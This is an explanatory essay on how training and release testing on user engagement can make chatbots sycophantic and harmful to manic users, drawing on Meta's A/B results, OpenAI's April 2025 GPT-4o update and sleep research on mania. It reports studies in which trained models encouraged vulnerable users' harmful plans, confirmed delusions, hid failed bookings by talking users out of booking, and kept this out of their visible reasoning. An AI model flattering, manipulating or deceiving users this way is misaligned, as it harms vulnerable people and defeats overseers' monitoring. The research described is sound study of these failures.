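Small choices about which prompts to train on can have large effects. The team once looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward scores. Longer conversations consistently scored lower, so this method picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, and the team replaced it. In another test, people sent 10.6% more messages when the model was trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations rather than from older versions' conversations. Each version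 therefore learned partly from conversations that its predecessor had helped to shape.

### Breadth, depth and the choice of a version

Before Meta adopted a new version, it ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Nie and colleagues define two measures of success. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. For *n* users,

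breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/7) Σ_d Y(i, d)

where Y(i, d) is 1 if user *i* was active on day *d* and 0 otherwise. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all:

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here Sᵢ is a user's total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and Aᵢ is 1 if that total is above zero. Meta reports the percentage by which the new version beats the current one on each measure.

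Heavy users affect depth far more than breadth. Someone who sends one message every day and someone who sends 400 both have a breadth of 1, the maximum, but over a week the first adds 7 messages to depth and the second adds 2,800. If 100 people each send 70 messages a week and one of them rises to 2,800, depth goes up by 39%, twice the largest gain that Meta reported. Meta's groups were far larger, and random assignment should divide the heaviest users about evenly between them, so a clear gain in depth normally means that the new version changed how people behaved. But the average doesn't show whether many people wrote slightly more or a few wrote far more. Depth can also rise when light users leave, because the average excludes anyone who sends nothing all week.

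The table gives the results for the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch. The last column shows how often the reward model gave the new version's replies a higher score than the old version's on user prompts.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
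| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, from different versions. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show only six doing so. Version 8 had slightly lower breadth (within the range of chance), and version 12 had lower depth. If every change lasted and each test used the preceding version as its baseline, the eight together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Those conditions may not hold exactly, but most of the gain seems to have come from active users writing more, and a smaller part from people using the characters on more days.

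Version 12 was the clear failure. The reward model scored it higher than any other version on users' prompts, but on prompts from Meta's internal testers it scored the new version above the old one only 43.7% of the time. Active users also sent fewer messages. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated, and cited this failure as another reason not to use the user signals as a direct reward. It also set a rule that the reward model should score a new version above the old one no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%.

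The evidence for that rule is thin. Nie and colleagues say that later versions followed it, but version 14 exceeded the limit, at 68.1%, and was one of the most successful. More importantly, the rule protects engagement rather than users. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, and the A/B test would have counted it as a success if the same flaw had made them use it more.

Meta used such tests to choose how to train as well as what to release. For instance, it switched reinforcement learning algorithms after a test showed 1.52% more breadth. So even a part of the training process that contains no user data, such as the algorithm, can end up tuned to usage.

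### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake with user feedback involved both a reward and a release test. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Urging impulsive actions is particularly dangerous when a user has mania.

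OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal and updates involving memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Han and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at Meta, where giving more weight to hearts left less room for training to improve helpfulness.

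A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This could help with flattery that people enjoy at first and tire of later, but it would do less for a user whose illness keeps their mood and use high for weeks.

The release decision is better documented than the training. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate updates, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it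 daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". The team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

OpenAI's own account matches the employees' on the main points. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, the company's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI says its A/B tests considered ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The more specific claim about users returning daily comes from the employees.

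A tester who read the replies could thus see an eagerness to keep people talking as a fault, even if the usage figures made it look like a success. It is less clear why so many users disliked a version that had done well in testing. People may enjoy a compliment and object only when they see that everyone else is getting the same one. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the average person in an A/B test.

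Within three days OpenAI began to restore GG, an earlier version from late March, for its hundreds of millions of users. This was only a partial remedy, because GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings or how much return rates differed between candidates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward and how much from choosing the most popular candidate. The two probably reinforced each other, because rewarding approval made flattering candidates more likely and testing for approval and return visits then favoured the most flattering one. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each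 release and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B results look good.

### OpenAI's stated targets

Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people have done what they came to do. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return visit as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

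In Meta's terms, OpenAI was rejecting something like depth as a measure of success and keeping something like breadth. This limits the influence of very long sessions, since a person who writes all night counts as one returning user the next day, just like a person who asks for a recipe. But if the employees' account is right, it would not have prevented the April mistake, because daily return was one of the measures on which HH beat the other candidates.

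The same statement announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's safety researchers had thought of these earlier, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and nothing came of the idea for months.

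Usage remained a business goal. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such a target gives managers a reason to prefer whichever candidate model brings more people back, but it is not a training reward, and there is no evidence that OpenAI turned it into one.

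Advertising could add to that pressure, because more use leaves more room for ads. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles for showing ads to some users, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The next month, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the introduction of ads (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She did not object to advertising itself, but had deep reservations about the company's strategy. Gizmodo reported her warning that ads would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules, and pointed out that the company's statement about engagement is not binding.

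The January promise is also narrower than it may sound, because OpenAI could keep time spent out of every reward and still choose between finished models by how often people return. To show that usage doesn't affect this choice, OpenAI would have to publish the measures it uses to decide which model to release, and how much weight it gives each one.

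## What a training process learns from a manic user

Mania can raise the signals that companies use to train and choose chatbots. Whether a higher signal from one user changes the result depends on where her messages enter the process. The worked example below uses illustrative numbers to separate the cases.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. In one week, 999 of them send 40 messages each, and the other, a woman who is manic, sends 1,000. She is 0.1% of the users but sends 2.4% of the 40,960 messages.

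### Her share of the data

If the company draws its training prompts at random from all messages, she supplies about 24 times as many as she would if it first picked users at random and then took one message from each. Meta's 3% limit on conversations per character would not prevent this, because her 2.4% share would fall below it even if she wrote only to one character that nobody else used. Nie and colleagues list no limit per user.

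Meta's removal of near-duplicates does reduce the effect of sheer volume. The company converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards prompts whose embeddings are close together. This might reduce three hundred versions of the same investor pitch to a handful. The filter would remove even more from someone who compulsively seeks reassurance by asking nearly the same question again and again, but less from a manic person whose ideas jump from a company to a novel to a lawsuit.

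The number of prompts she sends does not by itself determine which reply scores better. If the reward is sound, her extra prompts only give the chatbot more practice at conversations like hers, which might help. But prompts also affect style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. An excited user's conversations could likewise make a chatbot more excitable, even under a neutral reward.

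Her share of a rare signal can be much larger. Suppose the other 999 users put a heart on one reply in a thousand, roughly the rate at Meta, and she puts one on every twentieth reply. They give about 40 hearts in the week and she gives 50, or 56% of the total. If the company over-sampled replies with hearts until they made up a tenth of the training set, as Han and colleagues did, the replies she hearted would go from 0.12% of all replies to 5.6% of the training set. The real figure depends on how unevenly people give hearts, but a heavy user who gives them more often than others do will account for a larger share of hearts than of messages.

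### When comparing replies removes the effect

Suppose a user messages a chatbot about a business plan at three in the morning, and the chatbot can reply either "tell me more" or "it is late, sleep first". A well user has a 0.50 chance of writing again after the first reply and a 0.45 chance after the second. The table shows three ways mania could change those chances.

| User (illustrative numbers) | "Tell me more" | "It is late, sleep first" | Gap |
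|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Manic, same amount added to both | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Manic, odds multiplied equally | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Manic, stronger preference between replies | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

In the first manic case, the effect cancels. If the chance of continuing is q(y), which depends on the reply, plus m, which depends on the user's state, then the difference between two replies to the same prompt is

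[q(y₁) + m] − [q(y₂) + m] = q(y₁) − q(y₂)

and m drops out. Training that only compares replies to the same prompt learns the same thing from her as from a well user.

Illness can weaken the training signal as well as distort it. In the second manic case, mania multiplies the odds of continuing by nineteen after either reply, so the user becomes almost equally likely to continue after both. A person who answers nearly everything gives little information about which reply was better. The same may be true of someone who compulsively seeks reassurance, if they ask again whatever the chatbot says.

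Only the last case creates new pressure. It is plausible in mania, because advice to sleep contradicts how the person feels, while a request to hear more suits their wish to talk. But the phone studies can't show which case is typical, because they count calls and texts and don't record how people respond to particular answers.

A wider gap matters only for some methods. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and "tell me more" already scores higher with the well user, so the manic user's stronger preference changes nothing. Her preference would matter if well users slightly preferred the advice to sleep and mania reversed the order. Other methods change the chatbot in proportion to the difference in scores. If every message in the example posed this choice and the reward model could not distinguish the manic user from the others, it would learn an average gap of 0.052 instead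 of 0.050. She would account for about 7% of the push towards "tell me more", which is far more than her share of users.

Meta's current algorithm, GRPO, scores several replies to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. In its usual form it also divides by the spread of the scores, so a gap of 0.15 between two replies has the same effect as a gap of 0.05. The size of the gap can still matter when a company chooses its prompts. Meta came to favour prompts whose replies received widely different scores. Tripling the gap between two replies makes the variance nine times as large, so Meta's method would select prompts like hers more often. Meta limits this risk by measuring the spread with a model trained on annotators' preferences. The risk would be greater at a company that instead scored replies by how likely the user was to keep talking.

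### Mood mistaken for quality

The cancellation above requires scores for several replies to the same prompt. A usage log doesn't contain them, because the user sees and reacts to only one reply. A reward model trained on the log has to learn from different replies shown to different people, and it can attribute the effect of a reader's mood to the reply.

In another illustrative example, suppose the woman again puts a heart on 5% of replies and everyone else on 0.1%, and that tone doesn't affect anyone's decision to give one. The chatbot tends to match the user's mood, so 80% of its replies to her are gushing, compared with 20% of its replies to the others. Over the week, users put hearts on 0.55% of gushing replies and 0.13% of plain ones. Gushing replies appear to be about four times as likely to get a heart, even though tone has no effect.

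A reward model could avoid the mistake if it detected her mood from the conversation and adjusted for it. The model that Han and colleagues trained was given up to ten turns of history, which would often contain thanks and exclamation marks but would not show that she had already sent several hundred messages that night, or that she normally sends forty a week. If the visible text reveals only part of her mood, the reward model will tend to attribute some of the effect of the hidden part to whatever features of the reply are correlated with it.

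The mood bias that Nie and colleagues describe raises the score of every reply in a cheerful conversation, so it largely cancels out when candidate replies are compared with each other. But a bonus for gushing replies favours the gushing candidate every time, so the chatbot would learn to gush at well users too.

Meta's results suggest that this kind of confounding was not the whole explanation. When Han and colleagues gave the chatbot trained on hearts to randomly chosen users, the rate at which users gave hearts rose by up to 28%. If the reward model had learned only that happy people give hearts, a warmer chatbot would not have received more of them. The model must therefore have learned something about which replies people like, or at least about when they press the button.

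### What a release test would record

Random assignment in a large A/B test removes this confounding, because each version gets about the same number of manic users. But the results still include any effect the new version has on those users, since the test is meant to measure such effects.

Suppose both groups contain 1,000 people like those in the example, and the new version raises the manic woman's messages from 1,000 to 1,500 while leaving everyone else's unchanged. The average number of messages per active user, which Meta calls depth, rises from 40.96 to 41.46, or 1.2%. Meta switched training algorithms because of a 1.52% gain in breadth, its measure of how often people are active, so a 1.2% rise in depth could look like a modest success. Breadth would not change if she was already writing every day.

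With 1,000 people in each group, nobody could distinguish this rise from chance. If two manic users landed in one group and none in the other, depth would differ by 4.8% even if the two versions were identical. With a million people in each group and the same proportions, chance differences in the number of manic users would typically shift depth by only about 0.1%. A large company could detect the gain quite reliably and would have no reason to doubt it, even though all of it came from one user in a thousand.

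A seven-day test like Meta's would count the woman's 500 extra messages but miss the debts, lost job or hospital stay that might follow weeks later, after the company had already adopted the new version and started measuring the next one against it.

### Williams and colleagues' experiment

The calculation so far is about an invented user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on users' feedback would learn to treat vulnerable users differently from the rest. Later work builds on this experiment.

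They started with a small version of Llama that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The simulated users talked to it in four settings: a therapy-like chat, advice about risky actions, political questions, and a booking service whose booking tool always failed. In the therapy setting, they wrote about temptations such as gambling, overspending, theft and impulsive decisions. Training went in rounds:

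1. The chatbot wrote one reply to each of 160 opening situations, with a further turn in some settings.
2. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot on these twenty or so conversations and began again with the new version.

The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement within a few rounds when every user responded to such encouragement with positive feedback. One trained version told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was "clever".

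The researchers then made most of the therapy users resistant to this. A short profile described each vulnerable user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. That 2% is close to the manic woman's share of messages, which was 2.4%. Her share of messages is the fairer comparison because each simulated user supplied just one conversation.

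The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without a description of their vulnerability. In a variant with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned even faster to exploit those who liked red. In another variant, the initial information was identical for both kinds of user, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot could similarly respond to some habit of manic writing without anything resembling a diagnosis, and it would sometimes treat a well person who writes that way the same.

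The design also lacks the protection of comparing replies to the same prompt, because each opening received only one reply and the researchers chose the best conversations from across all users. In a batch of 160 conversations with 2% vulnerable users, about three would come from those users. If all three were among the ten best rated, they would supply 30% of the positive examples. A real user who was delighted by everything would have the same advantage whatever the chatbot wrote. This makes the experiment a better model of training on raw thumbs-up data than of Meta's rejection sampling.

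### Why the mitigations partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to each training round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a company relying on those scores could have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also used a stronger language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot instead began to talk users out of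 booking, which hid the failure in a way the filter was less likely to catch.

Testing after training did not reliably reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks contained few of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. A test of whether a chatbot encourages mania could miss the behaviour for the same reason if its prompts were calm and well organised.

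The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose what the vulnerable ones would like. They acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, and argue that they only needed to show that targeting can emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it does. None of the simulated users was manic, and no reply made any of them more ill. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how training responds to a certain pattern of feedback, but it provides no evidence that manic people produce that pattern.

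### Newer experiments

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested the idea with the comparison that the earlier design lacked. They trained eleven models with GRPO. Each model generated five replies to each prompt and learned from the differences between their scores. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. A separate language model then rated how harmful the replies to each group were.

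Targeting still emerged in some models, as expected from the cancellation argument. Comparing replies can cancel out a user's tendency to rate everything higher, but it could not remove this effect because the vulnerable users preferred different replies than other users did.

The results for model size were less expected. In the therapy setting, larger models were less harmful to vulnerable users, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm between the two groups. (A value of −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap.) In the advice and political-question settings, larger models were worse, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 respectively.

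The therapy prompts stated the user's vulnerability outright, while in the other two settings the model had to infer it from how the user wrote. In the advice setting, for instance, vulnerable users sounded more eager for validation. When the researchers changed this setting step by step to resemble the therapy one, telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models were less harmful than smaller ones only after the researchers also removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

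A manic user's conversation with an ordinary chatbot is probably closer to the advice setting. Few people announce that they are in an episode, and many don't know it, but their eagerness for agreement may show in their writing. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. All eleven models also belong to older generations than today's leading chatbots.

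Some of the protection came from earlier safety training. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not received it became roughly as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. GRPO can reinforce only replies that the model already produces, so it has few harmful replies to reinforce in a model that almost never encourages harm. Williams and colleagues' method could select a rare harmful reply if it scored well among 160 conversations. However, a 4-billion-parameter model that showed no gap in harm at first developed one halfway through training, and it ended up larger than the gaps in the two smallest models in its family.

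Eshuijs and colleagues also looked at what the simulated users rewarded. Cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered the score. In the therapy and advice settings, referring the user to a professional also lowered it, while asking the user a question raised it. This resembles the illustrative choice between "tell me more" and "sleep first", and it shows that a reply can score well without being harmful. But the ratings came from a small language model that often disagreed with a second one, so they are weak evidence about real people.

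The newest experiment comes closest to the content of a severe manic episode. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave a model questions from simulated users about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights were watching them. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. The model was rewarded for agreeing with trusting users and for answering sceptical ones reasonably. It learned to confirm the trusting users' delusions and correct those of the sceptical users.

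When the chatbot treated these users differently, its written reasoning rarely mentioned why, so a company monitoring that reasoning for signs of manipulation could easily miss it. The researchers also tried raising the reward by having another language model rewrite the chatbot's instructions, without changing the chatbot's parameters. The second model often wrote the strategy into the new instructions in plain words, although in most of these runs the researchers had told it to look for such exploits.

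Here the researchers wrote the preference for agreement directly into the reward, so the result shows what training does with such a reward, not whether users would create one. Williams and colleagues studied rare vulnerable users but didn't compare replies to the same prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues did compare them, but vulnerable users made up half of their population. Neither experiment covers the case most relevant to a careful company, in which vulnerable users are a small minority and training compares several replies to each prompt.

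### Are there too few manic users to matter?

One manic user in a thousand is generally too few to change behaviour that a chatbot shows to everybody. In the illustrative numbers, well users favour "sleep first" by 0.05 and manic users favour "tell me more" by 0.15. If the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, training tips towards "tell me more" only when manic users supply more than a quarter of the messages, and the woman supplies 2.4%.

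A chatbot can answer different users differently, so a manic user's influence depends on her share of the messages that resemble hers. If 300 of her messages describe a grand plan after several nights without sleep, and the other 999 users send 200 such messages between them, she supplies 60%. Training could then teach the chatbot to encourage people who write like this while still telling everyone else to sleep. This could be how a minority of 2% mattered so much in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A company could add any number of healthy users without changing the result, as long as they wrote about other things.

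Evidence from deliberate misuse is also a reason not to rely on other users' feedback to dilute a manic user's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of planted feedback depended mainly on the number of consistent examples, not on their share of the data.

Manic users do not coordinate, however, and their feedback would be much less consistent than an attacker's. Some are elated and others irritable, and they write about different plans in different styles. A chatbot can respond only to cues in the text it sees. If manic users' messages look like those of any enthusiastic founder, the chatbot will learn how to answer them mostly from founders who are well. Rewards for safety and helpfulness also work against selective encouragement of manic users. Such encouragement is a realistic possibility, but nobody has demonstrated it in a deployed chatbot.

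The harm can also arise more simply, in a way that hardly depends on the number of manic users. A chatbot can learn to flatter from the ordinary tastes of well users, most of whom lose little by it, and then give the same replies to someone in the second week of a manic episode. In the example where well users also preferred "tell me more", they supplied 93% of the push towards it, so the chatbot would still learn to ask for more at three in the morning even if the company deleted all the manic woman's data. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update likewise doesn't depend on feedback from people who were ill.

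## How a conversation could feed the illness that drives it

The examples so far covered how the woman's manic episode would affect the chatbot, but the chatbot's replies may also affect the episode. If some replies keep her awake and elated, and she writes more as a result, a company that rewards the chatbot for longer conversations will partly be rewarding it for replies that keep her ill.

In 2025 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could bring on or maintain mania. Two years earlier he had raised the same concern about delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thinks the mechanism is different in mania, and probably not mainly the reinforcement of false beliefs.

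### Østergaard's hypothesis and his test

Østergaard suggests that one or more of four mechanisms may be at work. He tried them out by opening a free ChatGPT account and writing as if he were at least hypomanic.

- The chatbot reinforces elation and self-esteem. In its third reply, ChatGPT praised how well he was managing both work and family, and asked how he planned to celebrate.
- It keeps pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness. ChatGPT followed every change of subject, answered at once and often added a question. "Creative momentum like this is gold," it told him, before asking for his first idea.
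- It fuels hypersexuality, a marked increase in sexual interest and behaviour. Østergaard said he was flirting with a waitress during a family dinner, and ChatGPT drafted a suggestive message to her.
- It costs the person sleep. ChatGPT helped to elaborate his plan for an "astro-crypto" company, whose tokens would respond to the movements of the planets, and he saw no reason why it would not have carried on all night.

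Østergaard compares the overall effect to emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's mood. Here a chatbot replaces the other person and mirrors the user's elation.

Østergaard acknowledges that this was a single conversation, that he held it to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on. He still thinks it more likely than not that people with bipolar disorder get similar replies. Even if they do, the test could not show whether such replies raise anyone's mood or keep anyone awake, because he was pretending. It also used a 2025 model, and newer ones may answer differently.

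At the end he stopped pretending and asked ChatGPT whether it could see the problem. It gave a sensible list of risks, starting with the reinforcement of manic or grandiose thinking, and praised his experiment. The model could describe the danger when asked, but it had done nothing about it during the conversation.

### Harm without a false belief

The better-known concern about chatbots and mental illness is about beliefs. A user suggests something slightly improbable, the chatbot agrees, and the user takes this as confirmation and comes back with a stronger version. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. They simulated it with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user whose level of paranoia varied and the other a chatbot whose persona ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In 300 conversations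 of ten turns each, about a worrying event at work, each copy's paranoia increased the other's. No people took part, so the results are evidence about how the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but only weak evidence about patients.

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic description a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy one, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This objection largely doesn't apply to Østergaard's hypothesis about mania, because that hypothesis doesn't require a shared delusion.

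A chatbot could feed the illness without saying anything false. At three in the morning, it could give the woman an accurate summary of company law, a competent marketing plan and a fair estimate of her costs, and each could keep her up for another hour. Training a chatbot to be more accurate might stop it from endorsing delusions, but wouldn't stop it from giving this kind of help. In severe mania the two problems can overlap, since a person may also develop grandiose delusions.

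### Sleep loss as a trigger

Lost sleep has the best independent support of the four mechanisms. In *Sleep reduction as a final common pathway in the genesis of mania* (1987), Wehr and colleagues argued that the very different events that seem to trigger mania could all do so by depriving people of sleep. Experiments had shown that sleep deprivation could switch bipolar patients into mania, sometimes only briefly. Because mania then causes insomnia, Wehr and colleagues thought an episode could reinforce itself and outlast its original cause. They described four patients who became manic or hypomanic after losing one night's sleep or several in a row. According to *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?*, the patients' histories ranged from bipolar disorder to no psychiatric diagnosis.

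Doctors sometimes keep depressed patients awake overnight because this can quickly lift their mood. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* reports that 5–10% of bipolar patients who have this treatment switch into mania or hypomania, about the same rate as with antidepressants. The treatment differs from ordinary late-night chatbot use, which may shorten a person's sleep by two hours a night for several weeks.

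Some people with bipolar disorder also say that sleep loss has triggered an episode of high mood. Lewis and colleagues (2017) interviewed 3,140 people with the disorder in the UK, and 20% reported this. Alcohol was the next most common answer, at 7%. People with bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania, reported sleep loss as a trigger more often (25%) than those with bipolar II (11%). But participants were relying on memory, sometimes of events many years earlier, and may have mistaken the first symptom of an episode for its cause.

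Studies that follow patients over time should be better at separating the two, but *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood* describes their findings on sleep loss before episodes as mixed. Another difficulty, which Park (2026) points out in *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, is that sleep loss is very common and mania is rare. Overall, the evidence suggests that sleep loss can cause mania in a susceptible minority. A chatbot could keep those people awake, as night shifts, long flights and new babies can.

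### Light in the bedroom

A late conversation also usually exposes the user to light from a screen. The idea that artificial light could worsen bipolar disorder by extending the day predates smartphones. It led Wehr, Turner and colleagues to prescribe long nights in darkness for a patient with rapidly cycling bipolar disorder, as described in *Treatment of a rapidly cycling bipolar patient by using extended bed rest*.

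The main evidence on relapse comes from the Japanese cohort mentioned earlier. Esaki and colleagues measured the light in 172 patients' bedrooms for seven nights and followed them for two years, during which 39 had a manic or hypomanic episode. Bipolar News' *Nighttime Bedroom Light Exposure Increases Episode Relapses in Bipolar Disorder* (2023) reports that patients whose bedrooms averaged at least 3 lux had manic or hypomanic relapses at about 2.5 times the rate of those with darker bedrooms (95% interval 1.33 to 4.84).

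Three lux is dim, and many patients sleep with at least that much light. The median was 2.3 lux among 204 patients from the same cohort in *Interaction of daytime and nighttime light exposure on objective sleep quality*. The finding therefore concerns ordinary bedrooms, but it doesn't show that light caused the relapses, because people who already sleep badly are more likely to get up and turn on a lamp. The threshold also can't be converted into a safe amount of phone use, because a phone held close to the face may send much more light to the eyes than to a meter elsewhere in the room.

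### Elation and progress towards a goal

The closest independent evidence on elation comes from studies of mania after people achieve something. *Social and environmental variables as predictors of mania* (Johnson and Weinberg, 2022) reviewed 30 studies that followed people over time. In several, manic symptoms, but not depressive ones, increased after events such as finishing a degree, getting married or having a child. The first of these studies had only 43 participants, all with bipolar I disorder, but two later ones, with 125 and 68 participants, found the same. The researchers controlled for earlier symptoms and excluded events that the illness might have caused, which makes it less likely that rising mania led people to achieve more.

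Achieving a goal appears to have a stronger effect than pleasant events in general. This suggests that a chatbot's useful work may matter more than its flattery. A compliment is just a pleasant event, but getting a company name, a pitch and a list of investors within ten minutes can feel like real progress. In a study with daily monitoring, people with bipolar disorder became more active and energised than healthy people after initial progress towards a goal. Setting new goals and spending more time on them also predicted more manic symptoms over the following months. These studies did not involve chatbots, and drafting a pitch is a much smaller event than getting married, but a chatbot can provide such small successes many times a night.

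There is some direct evidence that a chatbot can affect mood. In a study cited by Dohnány and colleagues, the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's mood ratings. But the study was not about mental illness, and a brief lift in mood is very different from a week of mania.

The other two mechanisms have much less support. Answering at the speed of someone's racing thoughts might speed those thoughts up, or it might let the person finish with an idea and put it aside. Help with sexual pursuits could clearly do damage, such as by ending the person's marriage, but it's less obvious that it would make the episode itself longer or more severe.

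### The loop, step by step

If the better-supported mechanisms work as proposed, they form a loop:

1. The woman's mood and energy rise a little, for whatever reason, and she wants to talk.
2. It is late and her husband is asleep, so she opens the chatbot, which welcomes each idea and asks for the next.
3. The conversation continues past the time when she would otherwise have gone to sleep.
4. The lost sleep, and the sense of having achieved a great deal overnight, raise her mood and energy further.
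5. The next evening she has more ideas, feels less need for sleep and starts writing earlier.

The table shows where the evidence for each link comes from.

| Link | Evidence without chatbots | Evidence with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Replies raise mood | Manic symptoms increase after people reach goals | Tone of replies affects mood ratings, but not tested in mania |
| Replies speed up racing thoughts | Little or none | Østergaard's conversation shows such replies, not their effect |
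| Replies increase hypersexuality | Little or none | Østergaard's conversation shows such replies, not their effect |
| Conversations reduce sleep | Not applicable | Individual cases of heavy late-night use |
| Lost sleep brings on mania | Sleep-deprivation experiments and patients' reports, with mixed results over time | Link does not depend on a chatbot |

No experiment has tested the whole loop. The biggest gap in the evidence is whether chatbots keep people up, because the research on sleep deprivation is relevant here only if they do.

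Even a small effect could matter to someone who is already close to an episode. Suppose something raises a person's mood by an amount *x*, and each rise leads to a further rise *g* times as large the next day, through lost sleep and encouragement. If *g* is below 1, the total rise is

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot adds 0.1 to *g*. In a stable person whose *g* was 0.1, the total rises from 1.11*x* to 1.25*x*, or about 13%. In a person whose *g* was already 0.7 because lost sleep affects her strongly, it rises from 3.3*x* to 5*x*, or 50%. If *g* reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and her mood keeps rising until exhaustion, treatment or something else stops it.

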